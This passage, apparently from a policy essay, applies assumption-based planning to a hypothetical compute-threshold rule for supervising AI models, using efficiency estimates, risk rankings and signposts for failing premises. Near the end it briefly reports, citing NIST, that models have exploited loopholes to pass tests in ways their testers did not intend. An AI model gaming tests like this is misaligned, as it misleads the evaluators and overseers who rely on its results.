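The reply adds another assumption to the planner's list, that AI companies will soon automate their own research. The premises about investors and robots looked separate, but both depend on this assumption and could fail together if it is wrong. The step from automated research to robots is also open to dispute. A commenter with a lot of experience in industrial settings objected that factories are full of problems that software people underestimate, such as folding sheet metal, which is still very hard for machine learning.

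Not all of these threaten the deal itself. If investors lost interest in AI, the scenario's prosperity would arrive late or not at all, but inspectors could still count chips.

### Scenarios with an assumptions section

Some scenario writers do part of the planner's work by stating their technical assumptions. Each of the five scenarios in *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has a section of baseline assumptions. "Plateau" includes a paradigm premise, that models use up the high-quality data on the internet, after which more compute brings sharply diminishing returns. "Big AI" includes a cost premise, that training frontier models costs billions of dollars, which keeps newcomers out.

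The assumptions listed in "Plateau", "Big AI" and "Diplomacy" are hard to test because they include almost no quantities or dates. A reader can't tell, for example, how far training costs would have to fall before "Big AI" stopped making sense. CFG gives more exact definitions in its account of how it built the scenarios. It counts the data shortage as overcome if developers increase the supply of useful, high-quality text at least fivefold, and AI research as automated if AI agents can make the whole process at least three times as fast. Either definition would make a good premise if it included a date.

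The sections also describe the conditions at the start of each story but leave out what the policies adopted later depend on. In one ending of "Plateau", the United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The ban makes sense only if models below that threshold are reasonably safe to publish. But earlier in the scenario, developers get much better at *distillation*, training a small model to imitate a large one, and can fit state-of-the-art abilities into models that run on phones. Such a model could fall under the threshold. A government that copied the ban would be relying on an assumption that the story gives it reason to doubt and that the assumptions section does not mention.

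CFG's method may partly explain this. CFG started with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and kept nine. It set aside the supply of chips, the shortage of data and a global economic crisis as "upstream", because they matter mainly through their effects on other factors, such as whether AI can automate research. This is a sensible way to keep the number of scenarios manageable, and some of the discarded factors return in the assumptions of "Plateau". But technical premises are mostly upstream, and none of the nine factors is the cost of reaching a given capability. Anyone applying ABP to the scenarios would have to add that cost back.

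### Wording a premise so that it can fail

A premise on the list should make one claim, with a quantity and a date. "Scaling continues" does none of this. Someone who believes it could point to bigger data centres, better models or higher spending as confirmation, and could always say that a disappointing year was only a pause. It contains at least three claims:

- *Compute:* The compute used to train the largest model will grow at least fourfold a year through December 2030.
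- *Paradigm:* Through December 2030, training a model with ten times as much compute, by otherwise unchanged methods, will reduce its errors on a fixed set of hard tasks by at least a quarter.
- *Cost:* In December 2030, it will still cost more than 100 million dollars to train a model as capable as the best one of December 2026.

The first claim roughly extends the past, since the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The figures in the other two claims are only illustrations. The claims can fail separately. In CFG's "Plateau" scenario, companies keep scaling up training runs for a while but get little in return, so the paradigm claim fails before the compute claim does. A forecaster who expects very powerful AI by 2030 may need only the first two claims, but one who expects a few companies to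 control it also needs the third.

Quantities also let a planner compare scenarios. Dean forecast that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, to the equivalent of 100 million H100s by December 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million, so the forecast requires a fivefold increase in two years. Plan A's figure of 200 million at the start of 2029 requires a tenfold increase in three years, or about 2.15-fold a year. The two scenarios assume almost the same growth rate, so a planner who doubts it should doubt both.

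The number in a premise should be the point at which the plan's owner would have to do something different, not a figure taken from a trend. If the agency that enforces the compute-threshold rule has 40 inspectors who can each follow five models, it can cope with 200 models, so the premise should be that no more than 200 will exceed the threshold by December 2030. This premise already looks doubtful, because Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and, if current trends continue, more than 200 by the start of 2030.

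Planners should also avoid "may" and "could" when they list assumptions. "Cheaper training methods may appear" is true whatever happens, and it describes a threat to the plan rather than the assumption the threat would make false. Planners should instead list the assumption that no cheaper training method will appear before a certain date.

### The premises of the compute-threshold rule

The rule is a single sentence, and all its assumptions are implicit. Most of them can be found by asking what kind of world would make the rule a good one. The government has chosen to count compute, to count only training compute, and to start supervision at 10²⁶ FLOP, and each choice implies an assumption about AI.

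Comparing the rule with a more elaborate proposal can also reveal its assumptions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research. Restricting research makes sense if researchers could otherwise find ways to build dangerous AI within the training limit. The compute-threshold rule has no such restriction, so it depends on researchers not finding such ways before 2031.

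Plan A suggests another premise, that the government will know about every large training run. Locating 98.5 percent of the world's chips may be enough for Plan A, because a hidden project would need many years to do serious damage with the rest, but it would not be enough for the threshold rule. The missing 1.5 percent of 20 million H100s is 300,000 chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If they were gathered in one place and ran at full efficiency, they would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days.

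The government has to define "dangerous" before writing the list, or the premises will be as hard to test as CFG's. Here it means that a model could shut down a regional power grid without expert help. Each premise below covers the period to December 2030.

| Premise | Kind | Question that uncovers it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can train a dangerous model from scratch with 10²⁶ FLOP or less | Cost | Why does supervision start at this figure? |
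| Nobody can distil a dangerous model from a larger one with 10²⁶ FLOP or less | Cost | Can a developer get the same abilities without the full training run? |
| Nobody can make a harmless published model dangerous with 10²⁶ FLOP or less of further training | Cost | Who can change a model after its developer has finished? |
| No model below the threshold becomes dangerous when it has 1,000 times the usual compute for inference | Paradigm | Why count only the compute used in training? |
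| No more than 200 models exceed the threshold | Compute | How many models can the inspectors follow? |
| Nobody completes a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP without the government's knowledge | Compute | How does the government find out about a run? |

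## Deciding which assumptions carry weight and could fail

In the second step of ABP, the planner checks which of the compute-threshold rule's six premises are both load-bearing and vulnerable. Judging whether a premise is load-bearing takes someone who knows the plan well, while judging whether it is vulnerable takes people who know the outside world, and it helps if some of them aren't involved in the plan.

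### Testing for load

To test whether an assumption is load-bearing, the planner supposes that it is false and asks what the plan's owner would do differently on learning this. The assumption is load-bearing only if the owner would act differently, and bad news alone isn't enough. The belief that AI models will keep improving as developers train them with more compute is load-bearing for many scenarios about 2030 but, at first sight, not for the compute-threshold rule. If the belief turned out to be false, those scenarios would no longer hold, but the government could leave the rule as it is, even though its inspectors would spend their time on models less dangerous than expected.

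The premise that nobody can train a dangerous model with 10²⁶ FLOP or less is different, because once somebody can, the government has to lower the threshold or find another way to choose which models to supervise. The same is true if somebody can distil a dangerous model within that limit, or make a published model dangerous. If a model below the threshold becomes dangerous when it has enough compute for inference, the government has to supervise the people who run models as well as those who train them, which is a much bigger job. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a cluster of a few.

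The assumption that there will be at most 200 models carries less weight. A 201st model would require a forty-first inspector but no change to the rule. With 2,000 models, the government would probably have to give up inspecting all of them, so the weight an assumption carries is a matter of degree. Dewar and colleagues use this to shorten an unmanageably long list, by letting planners require a bigger change of plan before they count an assumption as load-bearing.

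### Testing for vulnerability

To show that an assumption is vulnerable, the planner needs to name only one *element of change* that would break it. This is an event or condition that differs from today's, could plausibly occur within the planning horizon, and is relevant to the plan. Dewar and colleagues accept ideas from any source, including historical parallels, simulations, games, gut feeling, and even extrapolated trends, provided nobody treats the trends as predictions.

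They warn of two common mistakes. People who work in technology often underestimate how quickly change *could* come, as opposed to how quickly it will. Planners also dismiss changes that seem to fall outside their own business. Swiss watchmakers, for example, produced the first digital watch but thought it a curiosity with little bearing on their trade, and Japanese companies came to dominate the market.

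Most assumptions can fail in several ways, and the planner should record each one. The US Army once assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Dewar and colleagues list five ways that assumption could have failed: an enemy overran Europe, the Europeans asked the Americans to leave, American public opinion forced a withdrawal, the United States disbanded its army, or the threat disappeared. The threat did disappear, although planners would not have picked that as the most plausible of the five.

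The list grows quickly because each assumption can fail in several ways. Dewar and colleagues advise against cutting it at this stage too, and give the disappearance of the threat in Europe as an example of an entry that planners would have been tempted to cut. If planners must shorten the list, they recommend dropping the entries with the lowest *risk*, which is roughly the importance of the assumption multiplied by the probability that it will fail within the planning horizon.

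### Asleep for 30 years

For Army 21, RAND needed to identify elements of change 25 to 30 years ahead, and the researchers worried that military experts would simply extend the present. They used a version of the Delphi method, which RAND had devised to collect a group's opinions without letting one member dominate. Delphi is usually used to reach consensus, but the researchers wanted to widen the range of ideas.

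Each participant had to imagine having slept for the past 30 years. The sleeper knows only that there has been no major nuclear war and that the Army's roles, missions and operational concept suit the new world, and must guess what those are. Before guessing, the sleeper may ask ten yes-or-no questions about that world, none of which may depend on an earlier question.

The researchers wanted only the questions, not the answers. An expert who uses one of only ten questions to ask about something presumably thinks that it could have changed and that the change would matter to the Army. The yes-or-no format kept the questions concrete, and the imagined long sleep kept the experts from asking about current events.

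Sixteen people began the exercise and 14 completed all three rounds. In the first round they wrote their questions independently. In the second they saw everyone's questions, and each wrote a new list of ten. In the third they ranked their own questions and explained how each related to the Army's concept.

The researchers then looked for questions that threatened any of the 23 assumptions they had found earlier. They did this through discussion, without a systematic procedure, and kept four pairs, each matching an assumption with a question. One pair matched the assumption that the Army would play a primary role in keeping the world stable with the question of whether the United States was still the world's policeman. Another matched the assumption that long-range weapons would be effective with a question about breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion and transport.

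A version for the compute-threshold rule could send participants to sleep now and wake them in December 2030. They would know only that governments still function, and would have to guess which AI models the government supervises and how, on the understanding that the arrangement works. Four years is a short sleep by the Army's standards, but they could miss a lot. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) counts at least four changes of dominant paradigm in the past eight years of language models. The sleepers might ask:

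- Can a university afford to train a model that could shut down a power grid?
- Can anyone download a model as capable as the best one of a year earlier?
- Do developers train large models across many small data centres?
- Do AI systems carry out most AI research?
- Do the most capable models keep learning while people use them?

Answering the last question reveals a premise missing from the government's list. Inspectors can compare a model's training compute with a threshold only if training stops before people use the model. If a model learns continuously, its training compute keeps growing and could pass 10²⁶ FLOP months after release. Dewar and colleagues recommend considering possible changes to find missing assumptions like this one, which brings the list to seven.

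### How the paradigm could change

Two RAND reports from April 2025 describe how today's methods could stall or be replaced. *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence* casts doubt on whether ever-larger language models will reach human-level ability. According to AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), RAND's researchers argued that these models are confident when wrong, rely on memorised material, and falter when a simple problem is rephrased. They also pointed to the limited supply of good training text and the cost of energy. They recommended also investing in alternatives, such as brain-inspired computing and neural networks that incorporate physics.

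The doubts about reasoning now look much weaker. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* records that in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 42 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which memorisation can hardly explain. But the alternative approaches could still succeed even though the main one has not stalled. A method that learned with far less computation would put dangerous models below the rule's threshold, and brain-inspired hardware might not perform the arithmetic operations that the rule counts.

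In *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Alkire and Ahmadi (2025) identify two main ways large models could keep improving. One is better training data, which developers can generate artificially or select more carefully. The other is designs that learn more efficiently than the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. If neither advances, they expect small models to dominate the market. If only one does, small models would still predominate, but large ones would have a role. If both succeed, ever-larger models are likely to matter.

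Their analysis complicates the result of the negation test, in which a stall seemed harmless to the rule. If larger training runs stopped yielding worthwhile gains, developers would put more effort into small models, many of them trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The inspectors would then be watching the least active part of the industry.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, suggests that recent gains in efficiency may owe more to better data than to new algorithms, and reports that leading developers spend billions of dollars on data. It finds that the algorithms in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, do not look very different from those in GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier.

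Developers have not abandoned large models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that compute for the biggest training runs grows about fivefold a year. But OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and concentrated on further training of a smaller model, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

How vulnerable the paradigm looks depends on how broadly the planner defines it. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* counts changes ranging from adjusting a model for each task to reasoning models that use tools, all of which kept large neural networks trained on text. If the paradigm means only such networks, it has not changed since 2018, but if it also includes how they are adapted and used, it changes about every two years. The broader definition suits this rule better because the arrival of reasoning models made inference compute matter, and the rule leaves it out.

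Barnett points out that if dangerous results require a lot of inference compute, only the owners of large clusters could produce them. That protection is weakening. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The premise about inference could also become safer if models stopped benefiting from extra thinking well before they had a thousand times the usual amount.

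### How the supply of compute could change

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute growth would soon slow because each expansion takes longer than the one before. A developer can rent a small number of chips almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a data centre for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years. The largest plans would require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build.

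Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait for returns, so investors who want to see them before they spend more must wait longer at every stage. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute by about 2030, but the longer waits would delay that to around 2035. Epoch AI acknowledged that a determined builder can sometimes be much faster, which weakens the argument. The AI company xAI, for example, finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

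Spending growth has not slowed since then. OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the argument. In November 2026, Epoch AI put the rate at threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. There is weak evidence of a slowdown in the total supply of compute, which grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, compared with the average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 that Epoch AI reports. However, the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

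Electricity and components could slow growth further. Epoch AI estimated that a power plant for a very large data centre takes two to three years to build. Delays in connecting data centres to the grid could also hold developers back, as could shortages of memory or chip packaging, the manufacturing stage that joins processors and memory into a working unit.

Growth also depends on money from outside the AI developers, whose building plans far exceed their profits. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending at nearly $700 billion for 2026, and even this was too little to meet demand for compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) expected more than $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied Anthropic's plans and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But the compute-threshold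 rule has four years to run, and investors can change their minds well before then.

A slowdown would help the government stay within its limit of 200 models, though probably not by much. At 30 percent efficiency, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 64,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for two months. Developers need half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, but they don't need a new chip factory. The longest delays hold back much larger future runs, while the number of models just above the threshold can keep rising. Epoch AI projects more than 200 models above the threshold by early 2030, so this premise fails if present trends continue.

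The premise that the government knows about every large run depends on where the chips are. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, which makes large runs easier to find. Chip smuggling would weaken the premise, and so would *distributed training*, in which a developer splits one run among several smaller sites.

Fast growth would also make hidden runs harder to spot. Bengio and colleagues calculate that on present trends the largest runs of 2030 would use about 3,000 times as much compute as those of early 2026. A run just over the threshold would then be too ordinary to attract attention. In a financial crash, failed companies might sell their chips cheaply, and some chips could end up with buyers the government had never heard of.

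### How dangerous models could become cheaper

Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Researchers often measure the rate of this progress by choosing a level of capability, finding the models that reached it with successively less compute, and fitting a line through them. There are few suitable models, so the results vary wildly. For example, about a month after xAI released Grok 4, GPT-5 matched its performance with around a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that this pace, continued for a year, would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

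The estimates worth using are still far apart:

- Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four studies into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. This is the newest estimate, from October 2026. Half its weight comes from the compute needed to run models, as inferred from prices, and the rest from training.
- Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the truth lies between twofold and fiftyfold. It covers training only, including the later stages, and is therefore closer to what the rule needs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a median of about tenfold from direct comparisons of models but called the method quite unreliable.
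- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works.

Progress could slow. Tadepalli notes that researchers can find each improvement only once, and that they have already used some of the easiest, such as removing duplicated text from training data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the measured gains came from a few innovations that help more as training runs get larger. In its experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds at the scale of today's models, slower growth in compute would also slow the fall in costs. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusions rest on extrapolating to runs 100,000 times larger.

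Progress could also speed up if AI systems improved the methods for training AI, and the resulting systems improved them faster still. In 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, this process sustained itself without additional chips. Tadepalli warns against reading the figure as a probability, but it is more than enough to make such a speed-up plausible.

Distillation is a separate mechanism, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger model's outputs and so avoids much of the training the stronger model needed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that this can reduce compute several-fold, though probably not tenfold, while keeping a broad range of abilities. The reduction can be far larger for a narrow ability, and on one mathematics benchmark it was more than a hundredfold. The government defines "dangerous" by a single narrow ability, shutting down a power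 grid, so the larger reduction may be the relevant one.

Distilled copies can be much weaker than the original model, especially when they are small. Epoch AI compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its distilled copies on competition mathematics problems. The original solved 79.8 percent, a copy with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) solved 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9 percent. Distillation also requires access to a stronger model, and a developer can withhold its best model or offer it only to selected customers.

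Published models remove that obstacle, since anyone can download the weights and continue the training. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best downloadable models were on average only four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI also estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, so under the rule someone could use 25 times that amount to modify a published model without crossing the threshold.

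### When the threshold stops working

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it is today's requirement divided by *r*ᵗ. If *r* is three, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (10²⁶ ÷ 9) in two years. A developer could then build a model with that capability using a ninth of the compute that triggers supervision.

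A capability that sits exactly at the threshold today is the easiest case, because it slips under at once. The government also needs to know how long the rule would catch a model that takes more than 10²⁶ FLOP now:

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Source of the rate | 10²⁶ FLOP today becomes, in two years | 10²⁷ FLOP today falls to the threshold in | Compute a dangerous model must need today to stay above the threshold until December 2030 |
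|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Low end of Tadepalli's range | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 years | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli's main estimate | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 years | 3.9 × 10²⁷ |
| 3-fold | The example above | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years | 8.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 year | 1 × 10³⁰ |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months | 1.3 × 10³³ |

Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At Tadepalli's rate of 2.5-fold, the rule stays effective until it expires only if training a dangerous model today would take about eight times as much compute as Grok 4. At tenfold, it would have to take 2,000 times as much. Even at the slowest rate in the table, if a dangerous model needed as much compute as Grok 4 today, the compute needed would fall to the threshold just as the rule expired.

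Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a model that could shut down a power grid, so the starting point is as uncertain as the rate. But the premise is vulnerable at any of these rates unless training such a model takes far more compute than today's largest known run. Distillation brings the date forward. If a dangerous model takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train from scratch and distillation cuts that fivefold, a distilled copy takes 10²⁶ FLOP, which is already at the threshold.

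Some flaws in the estimates matter less for this purpose than for others. For example, researchers often worry that distilled models exaggerate progress, because the usual count of training compute includes the small model but not the large one it was distilled from. The compute-threshold rule also leaves out the large model's training, so the higher rate is the right one for a developer with access to a stronger model.

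### Ranking the premises

All seven premises pass both tests, though the limit of 200 models is barely load-bearing. They can be ranked using Dewar and colleagues' formula for risk, which multiplies load by the chance of failure. In the table below, load runs from 1 (the government adjusts a budget) to 5 (it has to replace the rule). The scores are illustrative, and a real government would need its own.

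| Premise, to December 2030 | Load | Chance of failure | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can make a harmless published model dangerous with 10²⁶ FLOP or less of further training | 5 | 70% | 3.5 |
| Nobody can train a dangerous model from scratch with 10²⁶ FLOP or less | 5 | 60% | 3.0 |
| Nobody can distil a dangerous model with 10²⁶ FLOP or less | 4 | 70% | 2.8 |
| No model below the threshold becomes dangerous with 1,000 times the usual inference compute | 5 | 40% | 2.0 |
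| No more than 200 models exceed the threshold | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| Nobody completes a run above 10²⁶ FLOP without the government's knowledge | 4 | 30% | 1.2 |
| Training stops before people use a model | 4 | 20% | 0.8 |

Some of the scores constrain one another. Anyone who can train a dangerous model from scratch within the limit can also build one from a published model, so the premise about published models must be at least as likely to fail as the one about training from scratch. Distillation gets a lower load because the stronger model is probably above the threshold, so the government would already supervise its developer and could talk to it.

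The limit of 200 models is the premise most likely to fail, but it ranks fifth because the remedy is mostly to add staff.

The ranking depends on the disputed rate of progress. If costs fell only 1.5-fold a year, the chance that somebody could train a dangerous model from scratch within the limit might be 30 percent instead of 60. That premise's risk score would drop to 1.5, moving it from second place to fifth if the other scores stayed the same. With only seven premises, the government has no reason to cut any and can use the ranking just to decide which to examine first. Some premises could also fail together, which the ranking doesn't show because it scores each one separately.

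### Beliefs that experts share

Scores like these usually come from experts, who may all be wrong in the same way. Everyone in the Army 21 exercise worked at RAND, and almost half were Army officers on assignment there. Dewar and colleagues thought the group covered most of the relevant expertise, from regional politics to technology. Yet one of the questions they carried forward was whether any superpower could destroy the United States, and their examples were the Soviet Union or Russia, a rearmed Japan and an emergent Brazil, but not China.

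One question proves little about the group, but it shows a limit of the method. Circulating everyone's questions can only spread ideas that at least one participant already has.

Experts on AI progress share data as well as beliefs. Tadepalli combines four studies, including a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that found efficiency improved about threefold a year. Barnett cites the Ho study for the low end of a range, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses it as a point of comparison. MIRI's much higher figure relies on Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute developers used. A panel whose members had read all of these might agree closely and still have only one or two independent sources of evidence. All the estimates are also limited by how little developers publish about the compute they use in the later stages of training.

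Dewar and colleagues think outsiders are almost better than insiders at suggesting what might change. For the compute-threshold rule, the government could invite an engineer who runs a power grid, a dealer in second-hand chips, a hobbyist who modifies published models, and a researcher who expects AI to stall. The engineer may know little about training compute but has a much better idea of how much skill an attack on the grid requires, which determines where the calculation starts.

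It would help to collect the experts' scores before they talk to one another, and to keep the disagreements instead of averaging them. If an engineer puts the chance of failure at 90 percent and an AI researcher puts it at 20 percent, the average is 55 percent, which neither of them believes. The planner should ask each of them what event they have in mind.

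## Choosing signposts that show an assumption is failing

The compute-threshold rule depends on seven premises, and any of them could fail before the rule expires in December 2030. In the third step of ABP, the government decides which events would show that a premise is failing. Dewar and colleagues recommend doing this even when a plan needs no further action, because its assumptions can still weaken.

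The planner starts with the ways each assumption could fail, identified in the second step. For each possible failure, the planner asks what would have to happen first and who could see it. The planner then writes down the signpost's current value, the value that will count as a warning, where the figure comes from and who will check it.

Most assumptions need several signposts because they can fail in several ways. One signpost can also be relevant to several assumptions. In 1985, for example, signs that the Soviet Union was about to break up would have weakened assumptions about nuclear deterrence, the location of American bases and the future of NATO.

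Planners can wait to monitor some signposts until another one appears. For example, testing every downloadable AI model on a simulated power grid would be expensive, so the government could wait to start until a closed model first passes the test. Planners never need to monitor some other details. If the Army wants to know whether it will have to clean up environmental disasters, it doesn't have to track the reactor faults that would interest a nuclear engineer.

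### Weapons tests and United Nations interventions

Dewar and colleagues require a signpost to be unambiguous and genuine (not faked). Their examples of fakes include a bank robber waving an unloaded gun and a buyer who insists that an offer is final.

Dewar and colleagues found it harder to make signposts unambiguous. In one of the worlds that RAND explored for Army 21, the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman. A UN intervention in a new conflict would be a genuine sign of this, since nobody would have a reason to stage one. But one intervention would prove little, and they doubted that even seven in a row would be conclusive. They counted the UN's deployment of troops to Croatia in the early 1990s as further evidence, but equivocal, because the fighting was within one country. The workshop participants also looked hard for signs that the Army was turning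 towards domestic work, such as violent unrest or a debate about national service, but found no single event that would clearly signal the change.

Signposts for technology were easier to choose. In another imagined world, enemies had learned to defeat the Army's long-range weapons. Before that could happen, someone would have to demonstrate the countermeasures, put them into service and spread them to other armies. Outsiders could see each stage, and because the time from demonstration to service is fairly well known, the Army could use a demonstration to estimate roughly when the later stages would come. The workshop also listed a war in which the long-range weapons plainly failed, but that signpost would come too late for anyone who had waited for it.

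AI has a similar schedule. The best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the lag at a year or less for open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip. If a closed model is shown to be able to attack a power grid, the government can expect a downloadable equivalent within months and one that runs on home computers after about a year. A replacement law that takes three years would need a signpost that appears well before that demonstration.

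Someone also has to be able to observe the signpost. The Army's doctrine writers needed to know about foreign weapons, but intelligence and technology specialists were better placed to monitor them. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to name a suitable organisation for each signpost and check that the monitoring is feasible.

### Shell looks for a Soviet reformer

Political signposts can be clear if the planner works out what a change would require. Dewar and colleagues take an example from a book on scenario planning by Peter Schwartz. Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the Troll field in the North Atlantic. The investment made sense only if gas stayed as expensive as it had been for nearly ten years. European countries had informally agreed to take no more than 35 percent of their oil and gas from the Soviet Union. If relations improved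 enough for them to drop the limit, cheap Soviet gas could lower the price.

Shell's planners looked for a more specific signpost than "relations improve", which would have been as ambiguous as a UN intervention. They asked how the Soviet Union could open up at all, and reasoned that somebody would have to make the case for looser control of the economy, as Lenin had done with the New Economic Policy in the 1920s. So they listed people who might, including the politician Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

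The appointment was early, public and hard to fake. Eight years later, Dewar and colleagues could still write only that the 35 percent limit looked likely to fall. Their account is weaker evidence that the signpost changed what Shell did, because Schwartz gives no details of how the company responded.

### How far one signpost should change a planner's mind

Few signposts prove an assumption false. A reforming economist might have been dismissed within a year, and a new weapon may work only on the test range. Most signposts make a failure more or less likely, and Dewar and colleagues leave the planner to judge by how much. The calculation below uses Bayes' rule, which is an addition to ABP, and all its numbers are illustrative.

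Suppose the government thinks that a premise has a 20 percent chance of failing. It has chosen a signpost that it would expect to see in 70 percent of the futures in which the premise fails and in 10 percent of the others. Out of 100 possible futures, the premise fails in 20, and the signpost appears in 14 of them. The premise holds in the other 80, and the signpost appears in eight of those. If the signpost appears, the government must be in one of these 22 futures, and the premise fails in 14 of them:

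(0.20 × 0.70) ÷ (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.14 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 64 percent

The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the signpost also appears in 40 percent of the futures in which the premise holds, seeing it raises the estimated chance of failure only from 20 to 30 percent.

| Kind of signpost | Appears if the premise fails | Appears if it holds | Chance of failure if seen | Chance of failure if not seen |
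|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 10% | 64% | 8% |
| Noisy | 70% | 40% | 30% | 11% |
| Rare but striking | 20% | 1% | 83% | 17% |

Planners tend to look for the third kind, such as a successful attack on a power grid. It is persuasive when it appears, but its absence provides little reassurance because four out of five failures occur without it.

Several noisy signposts together can give clear evidence that an assumption is failing. Suppose each UN intervention is a noisy signpost, and each conflict in which the UN stays out counts as its absence. If the chance that the assumption is failing starts at 20 percent, interventions in three out of four conflicts raise it to 40 percent, and interventions in seven out of seven raise it to 93 percent. The 93 percent figure makes the interventions look far more conclusive than Dewar and colleagues thought, but it depends on treating each one as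 separate evidence. A single cause, such as an American president who preferred to stay out of foreign wars, could explain all seven. Technical signposts have the same problem when several come from one company's figures.

It helps to write down the percentages before the signpost appears, because someone who has just seen it can easily find reasons why it was bound to happen anyway.

### RAND's triggers for general AI

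RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to predict when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It suggests reconsidering any plan that assumes this is a long way off if either of two signposts appears: an AI system completes, without help, software projects lasting several weeks, or AI automates more than half of AI research.

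They also recommend tracking five broader indicators: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research, effects on productivity, investment in compute, and abilities that matter for national security. But they warn against letting any of these trigger a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute their significance once AI systems reach them.

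This caution is sensible, although it fits poorly with the two triggers. ABP offers a middle course by tying signposts to premises, so that planners at least know which part of the plan to reconsider, even if the response remains open. By contrast, when an AI system passed a bar examination, no official had to respond, because the result did not contradict any particular government's plan.

Sarma and colleagues are also wary of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. In 2020, when a test of expert knowledge called MMLU was introduced, GPT-3 scored about 43 percent and human experts about 90. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023, and many leading models have since clustered in the high 80s, where the test barely distinguishes them. Scores can also mislead before they level off. GPT-4 could guess missing answer options on MMLU 57 percent of the time, which suggests that it may have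 seen the questions in training. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also describes models exploiting loopholes to solve tests in ways the testers did not intend.

The first trigger has the same problem. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. Sarma and colleagues cite a finding that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to an Anthropic text on 53AI, a Chinese website, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least" 16 hours, the most that METR could measure without new tasks. A two-week project is about 80 working hours. At the historical rate, models would get from 16 hours to 80 in about 16 months, or by August 2027 if we count from the model's appearance in April 2026. They could get there sooner, since 16 hours was a lower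 limit. As the title of a 2026 forum post puts it, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, and METR would need new tasks to tell when a model reaches 80 hours.

Tests on real work don't have that ceiling. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave tasks from its staff's actual work to six models, including the two that scored highest on its own capabilities index. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This suggests that models still fall short on some ordinary office work, but it doesn't directly test the trigger, which concerns long software projects.

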